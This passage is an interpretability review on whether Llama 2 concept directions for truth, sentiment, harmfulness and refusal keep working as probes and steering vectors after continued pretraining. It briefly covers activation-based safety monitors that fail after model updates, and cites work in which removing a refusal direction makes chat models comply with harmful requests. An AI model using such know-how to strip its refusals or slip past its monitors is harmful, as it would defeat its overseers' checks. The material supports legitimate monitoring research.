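# Do base-model concept directions survive continued pretraining on code, mathematics and biomedical text?

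## Probes, steering vectors and continued pretraining

For each token (a word or part of one), a language model computes a vector of several thousand numbers. Researchers have found that some concepts, such as whether text is positive or negative in sentiment or whether a statement is true, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. They can use such a direction as a *probe* to detect the concept in new text, or as a *steering vector*, which they add to the model's vectors to change what it writes.

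Code Llama, Llemma and Meditron, which specialise in programming, mathematics and medicine, all descend from Llama 2, a general-purpose model family that Meta released in 2023. Their developers took existing weights and trained them further on billions of tokens from the new field. A direction found in Llama 2 may or may not still work in these descendants, and the answer can depend on what it is used for, such as probing or steering.

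### The residual stream

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. Each layer then computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network works on one token at a time. Each of these two parts adds its own output to the stream.

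The individual coordinates of this vector have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Copying a direction between two models trained separately from scratch therefore makes no sense, since the same coordinate is unrelated across the two. A descendant of Llama 2, however, starts training from Llama 2's weights, so the two models share their coordinates exactly at the first step. The training loss also gives no push toward rotating the whole space, since doing so would leave the predictions unchanged. An old direction might therefore still work in the descendant.

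### Finding a direction and using it

The raw material is a set of labelled texts, say true statements marked 1 and false ones marked 0. The researcher runs each text through the model and records the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one token, often the last. The simplest way to get a direction is then the *difference of means*:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average of h over the texts marked 1 and μ₀ the average over those marked 0. *Logistic regression* takes more work. It searches for the weights w and the offset b that make the observed labels most probable under the formula

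P(label = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probe assigns the label 1 if its score, w·h + b, is above zero and the label 0 if it is below zero. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced these classifiers to study what each layer of a network contributes.

Researchers mostly grade a probe by its *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so a perfect probe has an AUC of 1 and a useless one has an AUC of 0.5. Because AUC depends only on how the texts are ranked, adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, but can change how many texts a fixed cut-off flags. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a cut-off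 so that a probe for harmful prompts would flag 1% of harmless ones, then swapped in updated versions of the models. In the worst case, the same cut-off flagged 15.12% of harmless prompts, although the AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons.

A toy model with two coordinates shows how the methods for finding a direction can give different results. Suppose that truth adds (2, 0) to the vector and falsehood adds nothing, while formal wording adds (2, 2) and casual wording adds (−2, −2). True statements are then at (4, 2) and (0, −2), and false ones at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The class means are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so their difference is d = (2, 0), which is what truth contributes. But d is a mediocre probe because it uses only the first coordinate, where the casual true statement (0) falls below the formal false one (2). It orders three of the four true–false pairs correctly,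 for an AUC of 0.75. Logistic regression gives, up to scale, w = (1, −1) with b = −1. Subtracting the second coordinate cancels the effect of wording, so both true statements score +1, both false ones score −1, and the AUC is 1.

Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) computes v from the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts and adds it at a single layer. In the toy model, with v = d and α = 1, the casual false statement moves from (−2, −2) to (0, −2), the position of the casual true one. Steering along w would also raise the probe's score, but it would shift the second coordinate too, which carries information about wording but not truth.

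In real models, the direction that best detects a concept can also be less effective for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous family of directions between the two extremes in three instruction-tuned models. The best probes reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. When they steered for truthfulness, holding the disturbance to unrelated text constant, the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so the gap depends on the concept.

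### Where the three directions come from

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, described the sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of fairly small base models. They used templated film reviews and recorded the vectors at the adjectives ("incredible", "horrible"). The difference of means and logistic regression gave nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, where 1 means identical directions. Deleting the direction from the activations removed 76% of the above-chance accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences. Adding negative multiples of it to the activations while a model was writing a positive review made the continuation increasingly hostile.

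Truth has been harder to probe reliably. Early probes failed on changes as basic as adding the word "not", which raised the suspicion that they had picked up something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, returned to plain statements, such as which country a city is in, and worked with Llama 2 itself. To test whether their directions affected the model's output, they shifted the vectors of false statements along each direction and measured how far the model's verdict moved. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels the false statement true as confidently as it does a true statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with directions fitted on the city statements, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, even though the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter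 model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the gap depends partly on model size.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating false statements from true ones was opposite for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement shared one direction. The truth direction a researcher finds therefore depends on the sentences used to find it, so a comparison of base and adapted models has to use the same sentences for both.

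The third direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In 13 chat models, they took the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Adding the resulting vector made the models refuse harmless requests (one declined to list the benefits of yoga), and removing it made them comply with harmful ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a distinct harmfulness direction, so it is a mistake to treat the refusal direction as one, as many people have. They found harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens. When they asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to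 yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally did not. The distinction matters for base models, which have had no training in refusing. It makes sense to fit a harmfulness probe on the Llama 2 base model, but much less sense to expect it to already have a refusal direction.

Later work has weakened the case that each concept has one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal, and *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may miss part of how models represent sentiment. Most transfer tests still use a single direction.

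### Continued pretraining and its learning rate

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token of ordinary documents. *Continued pretraining* keeps the same objective but uses a new corpus. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, for example, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) took models trained on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text and continued training them on 300 billion tokens of newer English data or 200 billion of German. Until then, projects in a single specialist field had mostly used fewer than 10 billion tokens, though one code model in the DeepSeek family was trained on another 6 trillion.

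*Instruction tuning*, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, differs from continued pretraining in its data, scale and loss. It trains on requests paired with good responses, usually in a chat format. It uses far fewer tokens, typically from some thousands to a few million short examples. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but usually only the response tokens count toward the loss, and a further stage of training on human preferences often follows. These differences make it harder to infer the effects of one kind of training from those of the other. Continued pretraining on code involves far more weight updates than instruction tuning, but a code corpus contains almost nothing about how to treat a harmful request.

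At each training step the optimiser nudges the weights in a direction that lowers the prediction error, and the *learning rate* η sets the size of the nudge. A *learning-rate schedule* fixes how η changes over the run. The most common one climbs in a straight line for the first W steps (the *warmup*) to a peak η₁, then falls along half a cosine wave to a final value η₀ at step T (the *decay*):

η(t) = η₁ · t / W, for t ≤ W

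η(t) = η₀ + ½ (η₁ − η₀) (1 + cos(π (t − W) / (T − W))), for t > W

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that warmup exists because popular optimisers scale each step by a running estimate of gradient size, which is poor early in training. Warmup is usually a small share of the run. Ibrahim and colleagues used 1% of the steps, with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a final rate a tenth of that. A newer schedule holds the rate constant between warmup and decay. *Replay on Demand* (2026) used this schedule for continued pretraining, with a peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

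A finished base model has normally reached the bottom of this curve. Developers can then continue training at the low learning rate or raise it again, which is called *rewarming*. Rewarming helps the model learn the new material but makes it forget more of the old. Developers try to limit this forgetting with *replay*, which means mixing some of the original kind of data into the new corpus.

### Why anyone would reuse a direction

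Finding a single direction takes fairly little work. Arditi and colleagues needed only 256 training instructions. But each new model requires running the labelled texts through it, choosing a layer and a token position (Arditi and colleagues tried every combination and validated each), and checking the result on held-out data. One popular base model can have hundreds of descendants. Some labels also need expert judgement, and sometimes the original labelled set is no longer available. The temptation to reuse an existing direction is stronger in safety monitoring, because a probe takes far less compute to run than a second model that screens the text. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes the usual practice as an implicit contract in which the monitor stays frozen while the model underneath it changes, on the assumption that the representation stays the same.

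### Three questions in one

"Does the direction survive?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

- Can a *refitted probe*, trained afresh on the adapted model's own activations, still read the concept? If so, the information is still there in linear form.
- Does the *frozen probe*, with the base model's w and b unchanged, still read it? This has two parts, since the ranking can survive while the cut-off fails.
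- Does the old *steering vector* still change behaviour in the intended way?

They can differ in the toy model. If continued pretraining flips the sign of the second coordinate, formal wording adds (2, −2) and casual wording adds (−2, 2), while truth still adds (2, 0).

| Statement | Base model's h | Old probe's score | Adapted model's h | Frozen probe's score | Refitted probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
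| True, formal | (4, 2) | +1 | (4, −2) | +5 | +1 |
| True, casual | (0, −2) | +1 | (0, 2) | −3 | +1 |
| False, formal | (2, 2) | −1 | (2, −2) | +3 | −1 |
| False, casual | (−2, −2) | −1 | (−2, 2) | −5 | −1 |

A refitted probe, with w = (1, 1) and b = −1, classifies every statement correctly. The frozen probe gets half of them wrong, no better than guessing, and its AUC drops from 1 to 0.75, because subtracting the second coordinate used to cancel the effect of wording and now doubles it. Adding the old steering vector (2, 0) still moves each false statement exactly onto its true counterpart. The best probe direction has rotated by 90 degrees even though the difference of means has kept its direction.

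The opposite outcome is just as easy to construct. If training leaves the vectors at this layer unchanged but alters the later layers so that the output no longer depends on the first coordinate, both probes remain perfect but the steering vector has no effect. A probe depends only on the model up to the probe's layer, while steering also requires the later layers to respond as before. Among the three answers, the only guaranteed implication is that if the frozen probe still works, a refitted one can too, since the old w already separates the classes.

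Such splits have occurred in real models, but the examples so far come from related settings. Duan fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Frozen probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC in 43% of the cases, but retraining the probes on the updated activations recovered most of the loss. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that applying a steering vector to a model already trained with it removed the gain from that training. Sadeghi and Becker used a fitted linear map to transfer directions between unrelated model families. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUC. The difference of means kept 44–93% of its steering effect, and in 11 of 12 pairings it kept a smaller share than the matching probe. Part of that shortfall may come from the map, which is not needed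 when a descendant still shares its parent's coordinates.

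## How Code Llama, Llemma and the biomedical models were trained

A model made by continued pretraining starts with its base model's weights, and therefore with the same concept directions. How far it moves from them depends on the length of training, the share of ordinary text in the data, the learning rate and any changes to the architecture. The published recipes differ widely on all four.

Meta turned Llama 2 into a family of programming models (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023, *Code Llama*). Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023, *Llemma*) trained Code Llama further on mathematics. In medicine, Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues (2023, *MEDITRON-70B*) started from Llama 2, while Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024, *BioMistral*) started from the chat version of Mistral 7B, a small model by the French company Mistral. The Chinese company Alibaba specialised its general-purpose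 Qwen2.5 models for mathematics and programming. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the mathematical models were trained, and *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers the programming models.

In the table, B stands for billion and T for trillion. These figures are parameter counts when they follow a model's name and token counts elsewhere. A dash means the developers did not give the figure in their account of pretraining.

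| Model | Starting checkpoint | New tokens | Share of general text | Peak learning rate | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, 13B, 34B | Llama 2 | 500B | 7% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ (13B), 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ (34B) | 1,000 warmup steps, cosine to 1/30 of peak |
| Llemma 7B | Code Llama 7B | about 168B | 2% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 500 warmup steps, cosine towards 1/30 of peak |
| Llemma 34B | Code Llama 34B | about 50B | 2% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 warmup steps, decay to 1/30 of peak |
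| Meditron 7B, 70B | Llama 2 | about 47B | 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ (7B), 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ (70B) | 2,000 warmup steps, cosine to 1/10 of peak |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | about 4.5B | none | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | no warmup, cosine |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5 | over 1T | — | — | — |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Qwen2.5 | 5.5T | 20% | — | — |

### Code Llama kept Llama 2's learning rate

Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, of which 80 billion were code. The three smaller versions of Code Llama were each trained on another 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the original run, and a later 70B version on another trillion. Source code made up 85% of the samples, discussions of code 8% and ordinary prose 7%. In the 500-billion-token runs, that 7% comes to 35 billion tokens, about 80 times as much general text as in Meditron's retraining.

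Developers usually lower the learning rate when they train a finished model further, but Rozière and colleagues got their best results with Llama 2's original rate. They found this with the 7B model and applied it to the larger ones. They don't report the 7B model's learning rate or any comparison with lower rates. They were building a model to write code, so "best" presumably means best at code, and we can't infer from this result how the higher rate affected the concept directions.

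Another experiment in the Code Llama paper gives some evidence of how much of Llama 2 was left. It compared Code Llama 7B with a 7B model trained from scratch on the same data mix. By the end of training, the new model's loss had only reached the level that Code Llama reached about halfway through, 240 billion tokens earlier, and the gap was still growing. If retraining at the full learning rate had erased what Llama 2 had learned, we would expect the two models' losses to converge. Something Code Llama inherited was still helping it predict its data after hundreds of billions of tokens, though this might not include a direction for truth or sentiment.

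A short final stage prepared the models for long files by training them on sequences of 16,384 tokens at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. It lasted 3,000 steps (roughly 6 billion tokens) for the 7B model and 10,000 steps (roughly 20 billion tokens) for the 13B. It also changed how the models encode position. All the released 7B, 13B and 34B models went through this stage, so comparing them with Llama 2 cannot separate the effect of code from the effect of the new position encoding.

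### Llemma is two steps from Llama 2

Azerbayev and colleagues drew 95% of Llemma's training mixture from Proof-Pile-2, their 55-billion-token collection of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. Another 3% was general code from GitHub, and the remaining 2% came from the Pile, a broad public text collection. They used the Pile as a substitute for Llama 2's training data, which Meta has not disclosed.

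The Llemma paper gives the length of the 7B run as 200 billion tokens, but the run ended early. It was planned for 48,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, but the loss became NaN after step 42,000, which the paper attributes to either unstable optimisation or a hardware failure. The released model was therefore trained on about 168 billion tokens. By the cosine formula, its learning rate had fallen to about 7 × 10⁻⁶ at that point, roughly twice the planned final value.

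Llemma 7B had about 674 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2, a third of Llama 2's own pretraining, counting the code training, the long-file stage and the mathematical training. The learning rate also rose more than once. For the 34B model, it was 5 × 10⁻⁶ at the end of code training, 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the long-file stage, and rose to 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the mathematical training. If a Llama 2 probe fails on Llemma, the failure may come mostly from the code training. Running the same probe on Code Llama would show whether it already failed before the mathematical training. To test the effect of mathematical training alone, a researcher would fit the direction on Code Llama and test it on Llemma.

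### The medical models differ from each other more than from Code Llama

Hernández Cano and colleagues trained Meditron almost entirely on medical literature. Full papers made up 87% of the tokens, abstracts 12%, and clinical guidelines, the part they collected specially, about 0.2%. For replay, they added 420 million tokens from RedPajama, an open imitation of the original Llama corpus. They took most of the training settings from Llama 2, including a high peak learning rate. The 2,000-step warmup was long for such a short run, covering about 9% of one pass through the data for the 70B model.

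Meditron and Code Llama therefore share a base model and similar peak learning rates, but Code Llama trained on ten times as many tokens. Comparing them can help show whether training duration matters, although their data also differ.

BioMistral was trained much more gently, with a peak learning rate one-fifteenth of Meditron 7B's. Labrak and colleagues selected 3 billion tokens from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and mixed in no general text. They aimed for one and a half passes over the data within a 20-hour limit on a supercomputer.

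Code Llama, Meditron and BioMistral were all trained with AdamW, an optimiser that moves each weight by at most about the learning rate in a single step. Adding up the learning rate over every step therefore gives a rough upper limit on how far a weight can move. The sum is about 19 for Code Llama 13B and about 0.02 for BioMistral, roughly 900 times smaller. Weights actually move much less than this limit because successive steps partly cancel. Still, surviving BioMistral's training is a far easier test for a direction than surviving Code Llama's.

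BioMistral is also the only model in the table whose parent, Mistral 7B Instruct, is a chat model. Testing a probe from plain Mistral 7B on BioMistral would mix the effects of instruction tuning and medical training, so the fair comparison is with the Instruct model. Having a chat model as its parent also makes BioMistral the natural place to look for an inherited refusal direction.

The Meditron models do not all share a base model. The research group LiGHT continued the series with *Llama-3.1-Meditron3-8B*, which descends from Llama 3.1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 separately from Llama 2, so a direction copied from Llama 2 has no meaning in this Meditron model.

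### Identical text can give different activations

Even without any further learning, a change to the position encoding can shift a model's activations. All the models here use *rotary position embedding*, or RoPE. In attention, a token compares its query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens, and the dot products determine how much it takes from each. RoPE splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair i of the token at position n by the angle

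n · θᵢ, with θᵢ = θ^(−2i/d)

where d is the length of the query vector and θ is a constant called the base. The dot product then depends on how many tokens apart the two positions are. Llama 2 has a base of 10,000. In the long-file stage, Rozière and colleagues raised it to 1,000,000, which slows most of the rotations and makes distant tokens easier to use.

The pair halfway along the vector, where 2i/d is ½, turns by 0.01 radians per token with the old base and 0.001 with the new one. For two tokens 100 positions apart, the relative rotation is therefore 57 degrees in Llama 2 and about 6 degrees in Code Llama. Even with the same weights and the same text, this changes how attention weights the earlier tokens, and so what it adds to the residual stream. The first token is unaffected because it attends only to itself.

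The shift should be small for short statements like those in most truth datasets, and larger for long prompts. The whole long-file stage lowered Code Llama's scores by only 0.52 percentage points on HumanEval and 1.9 on MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python problems. A researcher could isolate the effect on a probe by running Llama 2 with a base of 1,000,000 and no further training, then measuring how much the probe's scores change.

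| Model | Training context (tokens) | RoPE base | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B, 13B, 34B | 4,096, then 16,384 | 10,000, then 1,000,000 | four, for infilling |
| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | reset to 10,000 | none reported |
| Llemma 34B | 4,096 | 1,000,000 | none reported |
| Meditron 7B, 70B | 2,048 (7B), 4,096 (70B) | 10,000 | markers for citations, figures and formulas |
| BioMistral 7B | 2,048 | no change reported | none reported |
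| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 4,096 | 10,000 | none reported |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 8,192, then 32,768 | 10,000, then 1,000,000 | markers for infilling, files and repositories |

The two sizes of Llemma use different bases for their rotary position embeddings (RoPE). Azerbayev and colleagues reset the 7B model's base to 10,000 before training so that others could later repeat the long-file stage on it. They left the 34B model's base at 1,000,000 because they lacked the compute to check whether the change would hurt it. Llemma 7B therefore encodes position as Llama 2 does rather than as its parent, Code Llama, does, while Llemma 34B still matches Code Llama.

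New tokens cause less trouble because each one adds a row to the embedding table without changing the existing rows. A sentence without new tokens still enters the model as the same sequence of token IDs. The infilling tokens, however, come with a different training task. For the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Code Llama, Rozière and colleagues cut most documents into three parts and moved the middle to the end, so that the models learned to fill gaps. They trained the 34B model without this task, which complicates comparisons between sizes.

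The released model files do not always match the papers. Rozière and colleagues name four new tokens, but the Code Llama 7B configuration on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists a vocabulary of 32,016, sixteen more than Llama 2's. A user wrote in the Hugging Face thread *The config.json does not seem to match the new instruction finetuning* that the released Meditron weights have only 32,000 embedding rows, which would leave no room for the added markers. These mismatches matter to anyone comparing weight matrices directly. A probe on the residual stream can still be applied, because it requires only that the vectors have the same number of dimensions, which adding vocabulary does not change.

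### The uncertain parent of Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder

Qwen2.5-Coder had by far the longest retraining of the models here, at 5.5 trillion extra tokens. Of these, 5.2 trillion were a mixture of 70% code, 20% general text and 10% mathematics, and about 300 billion more were longer sequences from whole repositories. Hui and colleagues chose the mixture by experiment. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, a 7B model trained on code alone scored 42.8%, against 62.9% with the final mixture. On common coding benchmarks, the code-only model scored 49.8 and the mixture 48.3. Adding general text thus preserved much of the model's general ability and lowered its coding scores only slightly. This result doesn't show whether general text also keeps concept directions stable, but it is a reason to treat Meditron's 1% general text and BioMistral's lack of any as real differences in the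 recipe.

According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the general model's 18 trillion training tokens already included data from Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. The base model was therefore trained on much of the specialist material before specialisation began, so a direction that carries over to these two models has survived a smaller change in subject matter than one that carries over from Llama 2 to Code Llama.

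It is also unclear which checkpoint the specialists started from. The Qwen team raised Qwen2.5's RoPE base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 in the last stage of pretraining. But Hui and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-Coder at 10,000, and Hugging Face's *Qwen2.5-Math-7B / config.json* also lists 10,000. The team may have reset the base, as Azerbayev and colleagues did for Llemma 7B, or started from a checkpoint saved before the last stage. Yang and colleagues write that Qwen2.5-Math starts from the Qwen2.5 base models, but its predecessor, Qwen2-Math, started from intermediate checkpoints of Qwen2.

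If the specialists did branch off early, they and the published Qwen2.5 were both trained further from a shared checkpoint that nobody outside Alibaba can inspect. Any difference between them would then combine the changes from both training runs. Llama 2 and the models trained from it are a cleaner test because Meta released the starting weights.

### Code Llama answers less truthfully, but that does not locate the cause

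Rozière and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Code Llama on the same safety benchmarks. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and its score is the percentage of answers that automatic judges rate as both true and informative. ToxiGen prompts a model with sentences about minority groups, and its score is the percentage of outputs that a classifier labels toxic. BOLD uses prompts from Wikipedia, and its score is the average sentiment of the resulting text on a scale from −1 to 1. In each cell below, Llama 2's score comes first and Code Llama's second.

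| Size | TruthfulQA (%) | ToxiGen (%) | BOLD sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.29 → 26.19 | 21.25 → 22.64 | 0.304 → 0.230 |
| 13B | 41.86 → 33.29 | 26.10 → 22.45 | 0.330 → 0.176 |
| 34B | 43.45 → 34.64 | 21.19 → 17.62 | 0.318 → 0.255 |

Truthfulness fell by 7 to 9 points at every model size. With 817 questions, a 7-point drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Toxicity rose slightly in the smallest model and fell in the other two. The text became less positive at all three sizes.

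Code Llama could score lower on TruthfulQA even if code training left the truth direction in the middle of the network intact. The model may have lost some facts, in which case the old direction could still separate true from false statements about the facts it retains. Its later layers may use the direction less than Llama 2's did. Its answers may also be terser and lose points for being uninformative, since answers must be both truthful and informative to score.

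Some changes in the adapted models' scores have other causes. On 32 questions from the SAT, the American college-entrance test, Azerbayev and colleagues measured 25% for Llama 2 7B and 9.4% for Code Llama 7B. Random guessing would also score 25%, and Code Llama fell below that largely because it often failed to finish its reasoning with a valid answer. On TruthfulQA, Labrak and colleagues found that models with unchanged weights scored significantly higher when the prompt described it as a test of truthfulness.

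On PubMedQA, which asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 72.2% after seeing three worked examples, and BioMistral scored only 37.6%. Labrak and colleagues suspect that an imbalance among the possible answers caused the low score. Compressing BioMistral's weights to 4 bits raised its score to 61.7%. Compression only rounds the weights and cannot add medical knowledge, so most of the 35-point drop was probably not a loss of ability. After fine-tuning on the task, BioMistral scored 77.5%, slightly above Mistral 7B Instruct's 75.7%.

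Stable behaviour is also poor evidence that a direction stayed the same. The 7B model's toxicity score changed by only 1.4 points, but its harmfulness direction could have rotated substantially if the later layers had adjusted to match.

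## How similar the adapted models' activations are to Llama 2's

Comparing the activations of Llama 2 and an adapted model on the same text is a more direct check than comparing their behaviour. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for Code Llama and Llemma, though its purpose is to catch developers who pass off a modified Llama 2 as their own work. That purpose requires a score that stays high for every descendant of a model and low for all other models.

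They chose *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA. Suppose m prompts go through both models. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the m activation vectors from one model, and Y the matching matrix from the other. In its linear form, the score is

CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

HSIC(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀ H YYᵀ H) / (m − 1)²

where H = I − (1/m)11ᵀ subtracts the average over prompts. XXᵀ is a table of dot products between every pair of prompts, so it records which prompts the first model places near each other, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables after centring. It equals 1 when both models arrange the prompts in the same way, whatever the overall scale.

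### Similar activations, very different weights

Zhang and colleagues used CKA to compare the activations of Llama 2 7B with those of each of the other models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA. They took the activations from layer 18 of each model; Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. They compared CKA with three older measures. PCS joins all of a model's weights into one vector and takes the cosine between the two models' vectors. ICS is a cosine between quantities computed from the weights of the last two layers. The logits method compares the models' outputs.

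| Descendant of Llama 2 7B | Further training (tokens) | PCS | ICS | Logits | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5M | 0.9979 | 0.9952 | 0.9999 | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370M | 0.9985 | 0.9949 | 0.9999 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8B | 0.0250 | 0.9994 | 0.9999 | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13B | 0.0127 | 0.4996 | 0.7033 | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama | 500B | 0.0105 | 0.2550 | 0.7833 | 0.9947 |
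| Llemma | 700B | 0.0098 | 0.2257 | 0.6367 | 0.9962 |

Unrelated models such as Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 averaged 0.22 at this layer and 0.24 over all pairs of layers. Elsewhere in the table, three CKA scores for pruned models match the entries for merged models to four decimal places. This looks like a copying error, but it does not affect the rows shown here.

The near-zero PCS scores are probably an artefact. WizardMath scores 0.0250 on PCS but 0.9994 on ICS, and other measurements show that its weights hardly changed. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that 80% of the 13B version's weights are within 0.0006 of Llama 2's. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, used their own measure of weight similarity and gave the 7B version 99.99%. Added vocabulary would explain the discrepancy, though this is an inference that Zhang and colleagues do not report.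 The embedding table usually comes first in the long vector, so one extra row misaligns every later weight with its counterpart. Chinese-Llama-2 has an expanded vocabulary, Code Llama has sixteen extra entries, and a single padding token would be enough to cause the misalignment in WizardMath.

The fall in ICS reflects a real change, but only in the last two layers, well above the layers where researchers usually place probes. Zeng and colleagues cover more of the network by applying CKA to the query and key matrices of every layer, after matching up any reordered coordinates. They report results in standard deviations from the average for unrelated pairs. Converted back to similarity scores, these results show that Code Llama 7B and Llemma 7B are both about 71% similar to Llama 2, while no unrelated pair exceeded 1.5%. Llemma's mathematical training thus seems to have moved it little further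 from Llama 2 than Code Llama already was. ICS is also only slightly lower for Llemma (0.2257) than for Code Llama (0.2550).

The same conversion gives about 50% similarity to Qwen2.5 for Qwen2.5-Math and about 38% for Qwen2.5-Coder. This is enough to confirm a common ancestor, but not to identify which checkpoint the two models started from. *Independence Tests for Language Models* likewise reports that statistical tests on the weights still link heavily trained descendants such as Llemma to their base model. ICS, however, no longer distinguishes Qwen2.5-Math or Qwen2.5-Coder from an unrelated model.

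Yu and colleagues report how far individual weights moved in WizardCoder-Python-13B, an instruction-tuned model built on the Python version of Code Llama. Eighty percent of its weights differ from that parent model's by less than 0.0002. The same share differ from Llama 2's by less than 0.038, a threshold roughly 200 times larger, so nearly all of the distance from Llama 2 comes from continued pretraining. The median difference from Llama 2 is about 0.02, far below the limit of about 19 set by the summed learning rate.

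Yu and colleagues also reset randomly chosen weights to their earlier values and enlarged the remaining changes to compensate. Instruction-tuned models usually tolerated this for 90% of their weights. But when WizardCoder's weights were reset to Llama 2's values, resetting just 10% cut its HumanEval score from 63.41% to zero. Code Llama is therefore not Llama 2 with a small, separable addition.

Weight decay may account for part of the distance. At each step, AdamW usually shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a constant, often 0.1. With a summed learning rate of 19, a weight that received no gradient updates would end at e^(−1.9), or 15%, of its original value. If Code Llama's developers used that setting, much of what the model kept from Llama 2 survived because gradient updates kept restoring it. Training might then have restored less of a direction that rarely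 helps predict code, such as harmfulness.

### Why a CKA near 1 can hide a lost direction

Code Llama changed a lot from Llama 2 by the weight measures but hardly at all by CKA. These results are compatible, because quite different weights can produce similar activations. But the CKA scores in the table show no relation to the amount of training. The finance model scores slightly lower after 5 million tokens than Llemma does after 140,000 times as many.

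CKA also distinguishes poorly between layers. Llama 2's descendants scored an average of 0.9585 over all pairs of layers, including pairs of an early layer from one model and a late layer from the other. A concept can be much easier to read in one layer than in another, so a score that varies so little with depth probably reflects something other than the concepts that probes look for.

Zeng and colleagues reran the CKA comparison on models trained separately from scratch. Llama 2 7B scored 0.937 against the original LLaMA and 0.948 against OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction. Zhang and colleagues had reported low similarity between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, so the result evidently depends on how one runs the test. Converting the standardised scores from the rerun gives about 0.92 for Llemma and 0.82 for Code Llama, assuming both lie above the average for unrelated models. On these figures,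 OpenLLaMA is more similar to Llama 2 than Llemma and Code Llama are, although they descend from Llama 2 and copying a direction from Llama 2 into OpenLLaMA would make no sense.

The formula allows this because rotating or reflecting all the vectors in X leaves their dot products, and therefore CKA, unchanged. In the earlier toy model, where continued pretraining flips the sign of the second coordinate, CKA between the old and new activations is exactly 1, but the frozen probe misclassifies half of the statements.

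Small features can also disappear without much effect on the score. Suppose that each model's activations have two coordinates:

X = (a, b) and Y = (a, c)

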